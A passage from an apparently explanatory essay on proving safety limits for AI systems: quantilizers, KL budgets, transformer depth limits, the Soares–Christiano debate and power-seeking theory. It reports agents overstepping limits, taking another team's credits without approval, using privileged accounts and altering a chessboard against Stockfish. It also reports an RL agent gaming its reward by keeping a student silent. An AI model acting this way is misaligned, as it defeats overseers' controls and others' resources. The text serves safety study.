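Suppose one in a million of the dispatchers' routes crosses a school playground. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten thousand chance of choosing such a route, even if the playground routes are the fastest, in which case a maximizer would always take one. The firm doesn't need to have thought of playgrounds, because the inequality holds for every set of plans. The same factor, 1/q, limits the average of any measure of harm that is never negative. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

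*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains, in a summary of Taylor's proofs, that no other method gets a higher expected score than quantilization under the same cap. If no plan may become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, an agent does best by raising the probability of the highest-scoring plan as far as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one. The plans it has used then make up exactly the top 1% of the base distribution.

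This is close to the novelty limit in a competence certificate. If trusted people would reach a goal with probability p, then ε is p/q, and nobody has to choose how to measure the distance between plans. But the proof covers only the quantilizer's behavior, not what its parts could do. The component that ranks plans may recognize a brilliant and terrible plan, and removing the random choice turns the quantilizer into a maximizer. A quantilizer also couldn't be certified as containing no search, because it generates candidate plans, scores them and selects among the best.

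### What the factor 1/q leaves open

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the dispatchers cross the playground once in a hundred routes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cross it every time. The base distribution also limits what the quantilizer can achieve. If only one in a billion of the dispatchers' plans would accomplish some task, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to do so reliably, and the guarantee then allows a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution to become certain. A quantilizer can therefore safely do only what trusted people would do fairly often, so it is poorly suited to discovering something new.

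Harm can also build up over many decisions. If the chance of crossing the playground is one in ten thousand per route, the chance of crossing it at least once in ten thousand routes is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the dispatchers. The increase is larger when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes five steps in a row and people would take each step one time in ten, so they cause the disaster once in 100,000 attempts. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 might take all five steps every time, even though each step is at most ten times as likely as it is for people.

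The firm can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. With q = 0.1, the five-step disaster would happen at most once in 10,000 attempts. But the system gains much less from this when the plan is long. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 choices between two options, and people pick the better option half the time. Their plans average about 500 right choices, and the best hundredth of their plans average about 542. Quantilizing each choice separately with q = 0.5 would get all 1,000 right, but people would produce that plan only once in 2^1,000 attempts.

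*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions in an environment with finitely many states, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. It assumes that costs are independent, which fits poorly with harm that appears only when several harmless steps combine. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. To build one, a firm would need a source of the plans that trusted people would make, probably a model trained to predict them.

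### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

Developers of language models already do something similar. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to earn a reward, with a penalty for drifting from its original predictions. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained agent's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to take an action than the base model is. If the agent always does something that the base model would do with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore lets an agent turn a chance of one in 22,026 into a certainty. The divergence of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 never exceeds ln(100), or 4.6 nats.

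*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a budget can fail when the base model only imitates the trusted people. Cohen would exempt pure imitators from a ban on long-term planning agents, but this paper considers agents that developers train for reward on top of an imitator.

One analysis uses an idealized imitator that considers every description of human behaviour a computer program could express. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each description gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what people did. For any description that fits the record, one can write a second that matches it until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever actions maximize the agent's score. Both predicted the past equally well, so no amount of past evidence can separate them.

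The second description has less weight than the first only because its program is longer. If it were 20 bits longer, it would keep at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the first's weight. The imitator would then have to assign a chance of about one in a million to people starting to behave this way once the event occurs, even if they never would. An agent can wait for the event and make the switch while diverging from the imitator by at most 20 bits, about 14 nats. Continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence, because after the switch the imitator gives a high probability to more of the same behavior. The real program would be more than 20 bits longer, but the extra length does not depend on the number of human actions in the imitator's data. The simplest event that has never happened does become more complex with more data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows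 more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The 1/q guarantee has the same weakness because it holds relative to the imitator, not to people. If people would never cross the playground but the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million chance to crossing it, the quantilizer may cross it once in ten thousand routes.

Nobody can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tried a smaller version with a language model, Mixtral. In a written conversation, an agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded, with 0.5 for an empty reply. The agent had a fixed KL budget relative to Mixtral for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which kept the student silent too, and then changed its line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it partly succeeded.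 It used most of the budget early to establish the silence and needed little to maintain it. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you."

This modest test used three runs with each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because its agent had not learned to earn much reward. A silent teacher is harmless, and the researchers say that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to confirm the theory directly. A sceptic could also doubt that real networks give much weight to descriptions that turn strange after an unprecedented event. But the experiment shows that developers should not measure drift per word. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, the drift per word fell, yet the teacher was silent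 at least as often.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would replace the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They use an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps only the descriptions of human behaviour that still have substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

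| | Wait | Take a side street | Cross the playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second description | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Third description | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, and it asks a person for help the other 30 per cent of the time. If any of the three descriptions is accurate, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of people, and a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as people do.

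This is the best available example of a novelty limit that holds by proof. The system stops in unfamiliar situations, where its descriptions of the people disagree, so testers don't have to guess which situations those are. The proof assumes that the imitator considers an accurate description of the people, among others. The comparison with the people's own record also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. That assumption would fail if a guard waved a dispatcher's van through a gate but stopped the imitator's.

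But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a real system. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all be wrong in the same way. The imitator also needs a person available to answer its questions. The sum over time of the cube of its chance of asking is finite, so the questions become rarer, but this bound still permits about one question per hundred decisions after a million decisions.

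### Layers as a limit on sequential steps

None of this limits the length of a plan, since people also carry out very long plans. Developers could build an agent that optimizes only its next step, and Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices need not reveal any knowledge of how likely different outcomes are. But even that agent can make a million moves by following fixed rules.

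The number of layers in a network is a more promising source of a limit. Each transformer layer works on every position at once, using only what earlier layers produced. If each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, one pass through L layers can complete only about L steps, times a constant for the work inside a layer. Leela's network has 15 layers, so it cannot work through a hundred-move line of chess one move at a time before choosing its move.

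*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, states such a limit formally. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can recognize only patterns that circuits of a certain fixed depth can recognize, however long the input. Guo concludes that no such network can decide in one pass whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected. This matters for planning because a plan exists when some route connects the starting state to the goal. The conclusion assumes that these circuits cannot solve the connection problem, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. It also applies only to inputs of unlimited size, because a large enough network could store every answer for inputs of any fixed size.

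Guo also limits the plans of a transformer that writes out its reasoning. For a network with L layers that keeps d numbers for each word, planning among s states with a possible actions, the longest reliable plan is at most a constant times

L² log d / (log s + log a).

The numerator estimates how much information the network can pass from step to step before errors take over, and the denominator is the information needed to name one state and one action. For a network with 32 layers and d = 4,096, Guo gives a limit of 89 steps in four-block Blocksworld, which has 73 arrangements. The longest plans Guo reports from actual models had 1.4 to 1.8 steps.

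### Checking the limit of 89 steps

The observed figure could rise with better prompting or training, so only the 89 could serve as a proven limit. But it rules out nothing, because a shortest plan never repeats an arrangement, and with 73 arrangements it has at most 72 steps. Putting every block on the table and then rebuilding solves any four-block instance in at most 16 actions.

The figure of 89 steps does not follow from the theorem either. With the unspecified constant set to one, the formula gives 1,257 steps, and getting 89 requires a constant of about 0.07. Guo attributes the gap between 89 and the length of observed plans to five causes, including unsuitable training data and the way models split text into pieces. Correcting for them reduces the limit to about 31, which Guo describes as closing half the gap on a logarithmic scale. The correction closes closer to a quarter of the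 gap, leaving a factor of 17 unexplained.

The proofs also have problems. Guo defines reasoning depth as the number of written steps multiplied by the number of layers, so a 32-layer network reaches depth 32 with its first written step. Yet Guo measures a maximum reliable depth, or horizon, of about 27 for such networks and treats a 12-step chain of legal reasoning as comfortably within it. The measured horizon must therefore count steps alone, but the planning proof divides it by the number of layers, which would allow this network less than one written step. In the main chapter's proof of the horizon itself, Guo divides a capacity proportional to d log n, where n is the length of the input, by log d and writes the result as log n. This drops a factor of d / log d, which is in the hundreds for this network, so the proven limit should be hundreds of times looser.

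A conference paper with the same title gives the work more standing but claims less. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists six contributions, none of which is a limit on planning. It reports that models tracking exact changes by written reasoning alone fall to 50 per cent accuracy somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. GPT-4o, for example, scored 78 per cent on permutation puzzles that need 10 steps and 34 per cent on those that need 30. The paper also derives a limit on how much information a transformer can carry through attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier words. For GPT-4o, the limit allows about 2^18,425 distinguishable states, far more than any of the paper's tasks requires. Guo, Wu and Yiu say that they do not deduce the growing errors from this limit.

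The horizon of 19 to 31 steps is therefore measured, not proven, and has the same weaknesses as other measured horizons. The two documents also give different accounts of what determines it. In the conference paper, the horizon grows with the square root of the network's width, so quadrupling the width doubles the horizon. Under the thesis's formula, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 lengthens the horizon by about 10 per cent.

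### Plans that can be worked out in parallel

Guo's planning limit rests on the premise that planning must be sequential because each step depends on the state the previous step produced. The Tower of Hanoi is a counterexample. When the solution starts from a full tower, the number of zeros at the end of a move's number in binary determines which disk moves. Move 700 is 1010111100, which ends in two zeros, so the third-smallest disk moves. The pegs it moves between also follow from simple arithmetic on the move's number. A machine can therefore produce all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks at the same time, without working out any intermediate arrangement.

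Four-block Blocksworld has a different shortcut, which starts from a list of every pair of arrangements one step apart. Joining pairs that share an arrangement gives all the pairs within two steps, joining those gives all the pairs within four, and seven rounds cover 128 steps, more than any shortest plan needs. Each round checks at most 73³, or about 389,000, combinations, and can check them all at once. This replaces depth with width, which is practical for 73 arrangements but not for the 3.5 billion of a 20-disk tower. So a limit based on depth is plausible only where there are too many states to list and no pattern like the one in the Tower of Hanoi. Somebody would have to show that both conditions hold for the dangerous plans in particular, and an unnoticed pattern would invalidate the proof.

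Relational networks, which planning researchers use because they accept any number of objects, have a limit that is easier to prove. They keep some numbers for each object and update them in rounds, and in each round an object receives information only from the objects linked to it. If the links join only blocks that touch, information from the bottom block of a ten-block tower takes nine rounds to reach the top block. In a network with five rounds, the top block's numbers therefore cannot reflect whether the bottom block is correct. A designer can loosen this limit by linking every block to one shared node.

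The number of rounds also limits only what the network can compute before each action. The Blocksworld network that Aichmüller and colleagues trained could carry out very long plans with a fixed number of layers because it processed the blocks again after each action. A proof that such a network cannot tell certain situations apart would show which problems it cannot solve, but would not limit the length of its plans on other problems.

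A limit on what a model can plan in one pass also does not apply to a system that writes out its reasoning or calls tools. On permutation puzzles, the models that Guo and colleagues tested scored 17 to 42 per cent with written reasoning alone and 76 to 94 per cent with tools.

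## Whether these limits track what makes a system dangerous

A proven limit on the length of a system's plans is useful only if long plans are part of what makes the system dangerous. In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that they are. Language models at the time were bad at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares claimed the two were more or less the same fact.

Soares's reason was that a long project in a large and surprising world runs into obstacles nobody foresaw, and no system can prepare for all of them. If forty experiments have two possible results each, a complete advance plan needs about a trillion branches, so the system has to think again after each result. It will never finish if its target changes each time. Soares therefore says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether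 or not it has feelings. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it emptied out some oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

A system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to reach, and Soares thinks an exact match is very unlikely. If the developers notice the difference and try to switch the system off, their attempt is another obstacle to the outcome it pursues, and by then the system is very good at getting past obstacles.

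The argument depends more on how a system responds to obstacles than on how many moves it makes. The rule program for the Tower of Hanoi makes a million moves without wanting anything in this sense, because if somebody moved a disk, it would keep applying the same two rules and might never finish. The Blocksworld policy that puts misplaced blocks back on the table is harmless, even though it does want its towers finished in this sense.

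### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" without wanting X in the way that matters for AI risk. A user can test this by asking the same question about Y. If the system gives equally good advice, it was only using its skill at predicting consequences, and the user controls the target by changing the request. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when people asked. The usual arguments about AI risk need a target that people cannot control or test. Christiano thought Soares had confused having such a target with being good at finding ways to reach whatever target a user names.

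He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, especially reward or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. But he linked this to general competence and saw no particular connection with long tasks.

People who sided with Soares answered that he had only claimed that ability at long tasks goes with wanting something. Whether people can see and control what the system wants is a separate question. They agreed that a system whose only aims came from its instructions would be much safer, but doubted that systems would stay that way once developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. They could add that a system able to get around obstacles to X can probably get around the controls people place on it. Christiano's test does not remove this worry, because the system keeps that skill when its target is switched from X to Y.

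Conversely, a limit on horizon could exclude a system that has no long-term aim. A system might work on a six-month project while a person rates each hour's work by how well it seems to serve the project. Training would favour actions that look good to the reviewer within the hour. The system might learn to mislead the reviewer, but it would gain nothing from a scheme that succeeded only in the fifth month. Similarly, reinforcement learning that rewards only what happens within a week gives a system little direct reason to care about next year.

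### What agents have done since

Agents now complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, so researchers can look for both kinds of wanting. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven jobs on simulated office computers. In one job, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could reduce the service's use of resources and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each job had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

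The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rules allowed it in 18 of those runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed a shortcut that served no purpose, the agents took it once in 210 runs, compared with 17 times when it was useful. An audit confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 runs. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of those 83.

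This is close to what Soares described, since the agents met an obstacle and found another way to the same target. But the target came from their instructions, as Christiano would expect, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The result is still uncomfortable for Christiano's side, because giving an agent a different job changes its target but will not make it follow the finance department's rules.

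Ability did not determine which models took shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 has a long horizon on METR's tasks but took none in 168 runs, and GPT-5.5 also took none. When the official route was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from a different team. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts. In a small follow-up with those two, reminding them of the policy cut the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4. The jobs were short and had no live users, so they test Soares's claim only weakly, but they show that a model can have a long horizon without being ready to break rules.

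*SysAdmin* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested seven leading models on system administration tasks, and an AI judge found power-seeking at a rate of 1.82 per cent. When the researchers directed the models toward such goals, the behaviour was easy to detect. The models apparently could seek power but mostly did not unless directed to.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a part that repeats from one attempt to the next and a part that varies, and calls failures incoherent to the extent that they vary. If a travel agent's software books Madrid every time a customer asks for Lisbon, the error repeats. If it books Madrid once, then Oslo, then nothing, the error varies. On all the tasks and leading models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. An agent with a stable hidden target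 should tend to fail in the same direction each time, so this is evidence against Soares's claim that the target will be stable but wrong, at least for current systems. It is weaker evidence against his other claim, because he would expect a system that wanders off to fail at long tasks.

None of these experiments can establish a motive. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) scores models' answers for reasoning associated with behaviour such as evading shutdown or running copies of themselves. It cautions that a high score does not show that the model has a matching internal goal or would behave the same way in other contexts.

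A simpler reason to limit how long agents run is that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, as OpenAI found. This would be true even if the model had no desires. The finding supports limiting the number of actions, as Osogami proposes, more than limiting how far ahead a system can plan.

### Harm from short plans

Suppose developers have certified that an agent cannot carry out plans that are longer than 20 actions, unfamiliar to people, or aimed at goals outside its training. The agent maintains a hospital's computers, and its training included deleting files. It can delete the patient records and then the backups with two commands that every administrator knows, without exceeding any of the three limits. Lowering the first limit to three actions would not help, because the harm depends on what the agent can access.

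Short plans can also add up to a long one. Suppose a model cannot handle more than ten steps at a time. A program prompts it to divide a project into ten stages, each stage into ten tasks, and each task into ten actions. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 requests, each answered in ten steps, and produces a plan of 1,000 actions. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and any wrong answer spoils the plan, the whole plan is right 33 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent if a checker corrects nine in ten errors.

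The first request is the hardest. A list of ten stages for building a factory is short, but choosing them well requires understanding how months of work fit together. A certificate that measured length by the time a skilled person needs would probably exclude a model that could write a good list, while one that counted steps would allow it. However, the stages could instead come from a person who knows the job, a published manual or a stronger model.

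Dividing a plan can also hide its purpose. A burglar might ask in one conversation when a street is quietest, in another how a certain window lock works, and in a third for the quickest way to the motorway. Each answer is short and familiar, even if the combination is new, so neither a limit on horizon nor a limit on novelty would block them.

Developers could apply the limits to the assembled system, much as Osogami gives cooperating agents one shared count. This works if one company runs all the parts and can see how they connect, but not if a user joins the parts on his own computer or remembers the answers.

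Soares's argument can apply to an assembled system even when it applies to none of the parts. A language model that only answers questions may not want anything in his sense, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward a target, and includes each obstacle in the prompt, will return to that target as persistently as any other agent. For now, such a system can be easier to control, because a person wrote the program and can read the target in it.

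### Harmless systems that break the limits

A route planner breaks all three limits, yet the worst it normally does is send somebody down a closed road. It accepts any destination on its map, and a route across Europe may contain hundreds of turns in an order nobody has driven before.

A chess engine looks far ahead and finds moves that no person has considered, but its calculations cover only the game, so it does nothing if somebody tips the board over or refuses to make its moves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report in which language-model agents told to play against the engine Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. Stockfish is the better planner at chess, but the agents were more worrying because they could do something other than make a legal move.

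A bundle of heuristics can stay within all the limits and still be dangerous. Suppose a network controls a power station with learned rules of thumb that keep one meter's reading steady. In training, a steady meter always meant a steady supply. If the meter sticks at a low reading, the network raises output a dozen times, until safety switches cut the station off and the city loses power. The network contains no search and takes only actions that operators have taken before. Like Barnett's lunar lander, it is competent but has the wrong target.

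The table compares these systems against the same three limits: no plan of more than 20 actions, no plan that departs from known ones, and no success at goals outside training.

| System | Horizon | Novelty | Unseen goals | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent that can delete records and backups | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | High |
| Ten-step language model called repeatedly by software | Model keeps it, whole system breaks it | Model keeps it, whole system may break it | Breaks it | Depends on what the software can control |
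| Route planner for any destination | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Low |
| Chess engine | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it | Low |
| Power-station network that follows one meter | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless testers include blackouts and a stuck meter | High |
| General agent working for weeks on a company's network | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | High |

Most of these cases were chosen to be awkward, so we can't tell from the number of mismatches how often the limits would fail in practice. The limits do exclude the general agent, which is the kind of system their proponents have in mind. But the route planner gets the same result as the general agent in every column.

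### How easily somebody can switch a system's aim

Changing the route planner's goal takes a few keystrokes, but the power-station network has to be retrained. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this property, called retargetability, and links it to danger.

Their example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish at an apple or a cherry. If the player values the ghost at 10, the apple at 5 and the cherry at 0, and goes for the highest value, Pac-Man dies. Swapping the ghost's value with the apple's or the cherry's makes him survive. He survives in four of the six possible ways to assign the three values.

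Turner and Tadepalli proved a result about decision procedures that take an input such as a set of values or rewards. Let A and B be two groups of outcomes. Suppose that for every input that makes the procedure favour A, there are n rearranged versions of it that make the procedure favour B. These must be versions the procedure could receive, and no version may be counted twice. Then at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. Staying alive leaves more outcomes open than dying does, so more inputs favour staying alive. They use "power" to mean being in a position to reach many outcomes, so an agent with many options is powerful whether or not it harms anybody.

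The result applies to a perfect maximizer and also to a simple learner that tries several actions and then repeats the one with the highest estimated reward.

Suppose a search program for the three-disk Tower of Hanoi is given a different value for each of the 27 arrangements and heads for the highest. Somebody could switch it off before its first move without affecting the result only if the starting arrangement had the highest value. Swapping that value with each of the others in turn gives 26 sets of values for which switching the program off at the start would change the result. The program is still no threat, because none of its moves affects the switch.

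Turner and Tadepalli say their result is not a cause for concern if the system shares human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if an input can change its immediate actions but not the final outcomes. They attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an early learning algorithm could not train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm explores many rooms, and rewarding swords instead of keys can send its agent to a different one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that most reward settings will eventually train agents that seek power.

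The argument is weakest where it moves from counting inputs to predicting behaviour, because developers don't pick rewards by shuffling values at random. Someone who likes helping old ladies across the road and is horrified by robbing them didn't avoid the opposite values merely by luck, even though the two sets of values are mirror images. Reasonable training data may likewise make most rearrangements of the reward values irrelevant.

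The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose designers replace "switched off" with a thousand harmless internal states that the agent can move among forever. By the same counting, most agents should now prefer to enter those states. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat the thousand states as one, then the number of states was never good evidence of what agents would do.

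Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power helps with many goals. But the claim may be of little use for prediction, because people cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives some support for worrying about the general agent in the table but not the chess engine.

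### Unseen goals as a measurement of retargetability

For a system that takes a goal as input, the goal can serve as the input in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. A tester can give the system different goals and report the share it reaches. The Tower of Hanoi search program would reach a far larger share than the rule program. This share is a reasonable measure of how far a user can redirect a finished system.

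Retargetability, as the theorem defines it, is not quite the same as the ability to pursue goals stated by a user. A program that picks at random among Pac-Man's three endings survives two times in three whatever its input. It therefore counts as retargetable from death to survival, but nobody can steer it, so it would do badly on a test of user-stated goals.

A system may also be easy to retrain toward a new goal even if its users cannot give it one. The agent that collected useless keys takes no goal as input, but whoever trained it could probably have made it pursue chests by training it on more mazes where keys were plentiful. To measure this kind of retargetability, testers would have to retrain the system toward several new goals and record how much data and computation each one took. When a model's weights are public, how much data and computation retraining takes matters more than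 whether users can give the model a new goal, because anyone can retrain it.

Even a good measurement would not settle whether a high score is bad. Christiano's reply treats an aim that people can change as a safety feature, whereas Turner and Tadepalli treat it as a risk. Users who can redirect a system can correct its mistakes, but a thief can redirect it too. The power-station network scores almost zero, yet it is the hardest system in the table to correct, because no instruction will make it stop following the meter. A strict limit on unseen goals would therefore favour systems that ignore new instructions, including instructions to stop.

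### Limits for each domain

The chess engine and the general agent differ mainly in what their plans can change. A certificate could therefore set a separate limit for each domain, meaning a part of the world that a system might affect, such as a chessboard, a bank account or a hospital's records. For each domain D, it would claim:

For every goal g in G_D with L(g) > n_D, P(success on g | C) ≤ ε_D.

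Here G_D contains goals that amount to changing something in D, and n_D is the longest plan the certificate allows there. n_D can be unlimited for a chessboard, but it should be zero for deleting a hospital's backups, so that the claim rules out even a single command.

This sorts the systems in the table much better. The chess engine and the route planner can plan any number of steps ahead. The hospital agent breaks its limit with one command, so the hospital has to remove its permission to delete backups. The owners of the power station could fit the generator with a device that stops anyone from raising output by more than a set amount in an hour. The device would work whatever rules the network had learned, provided someone had realized that rapid increases were the danger.

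A domain limit also interferes less with routine work. If only payments were limited, and not reading invoices, the agent that checks invoices overnight could read until morning and ask once for approval of the total.

Joined plans also become easier to handle, as long as every effect passes through one place. If the finance system requires approval to move more than a set number of credits a day, the limit applies equally to one agent with a long plan and a hundred agents with short ones, because the system only has to count credits, not examine the plans.

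The first difficulty is working out what a system can change. The agents that altered the chessboard were supposed to be playing chess, and defining their domain by that task would have given them unlimited planning horizons. The domain has to follow from the system's access to files, accounts and machines, which may be much wider than anyone intended.

Developers can often enforce the limit by withholding access, without certifying anything about planning. But a capable agent might obtain access that nobody gave it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed one task in which an agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline, and the shortcut was to use a different account with higher privileges. So any domain limit that relies on withheld access also depends on the claim that the system cannot gain access to new domains more often than ε. This claim is trivial for a route planner,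 but it is perhaps the hardest competence claim for a general model that writes software, because finding a security hole to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to get in.

Written advice can also get around the limit. A system that only produces text directly affects nothing but a screen, but its readers can act in any domain. Any limit based on the system's own access would allow the burglar's three questions. Developers could also count what readers might do with the advice, but then nearly every domain limit would apply to a general assistant.

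Systems with a narrow reach, such as game engines, route planners and controllers behind a physical safeguard, pass easily. Broader systems have more difficulty passing, such as general coding assistants, agents that run a company's computers without supervision, and advisers that answer questions on any subject. Companies want these broader systems because they can work across domains. If a developer could not show that such a system was unable to gain new access, the developer would have to withdraw it, have people approve more of its actions, or cut it off from most of the tools that make it useful.

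Changing the domain can avoid some of that loss. If the hospital keeps a second set of backups on a machine the agent cannot reach over any network, restoring deleted records might take a day's work, and the hospital could reasonably let the agent do much more on its own. Banks can sometimes reverse a transfer too, but nobody can undo the harm from a blackout that stops somebody's ventilator.
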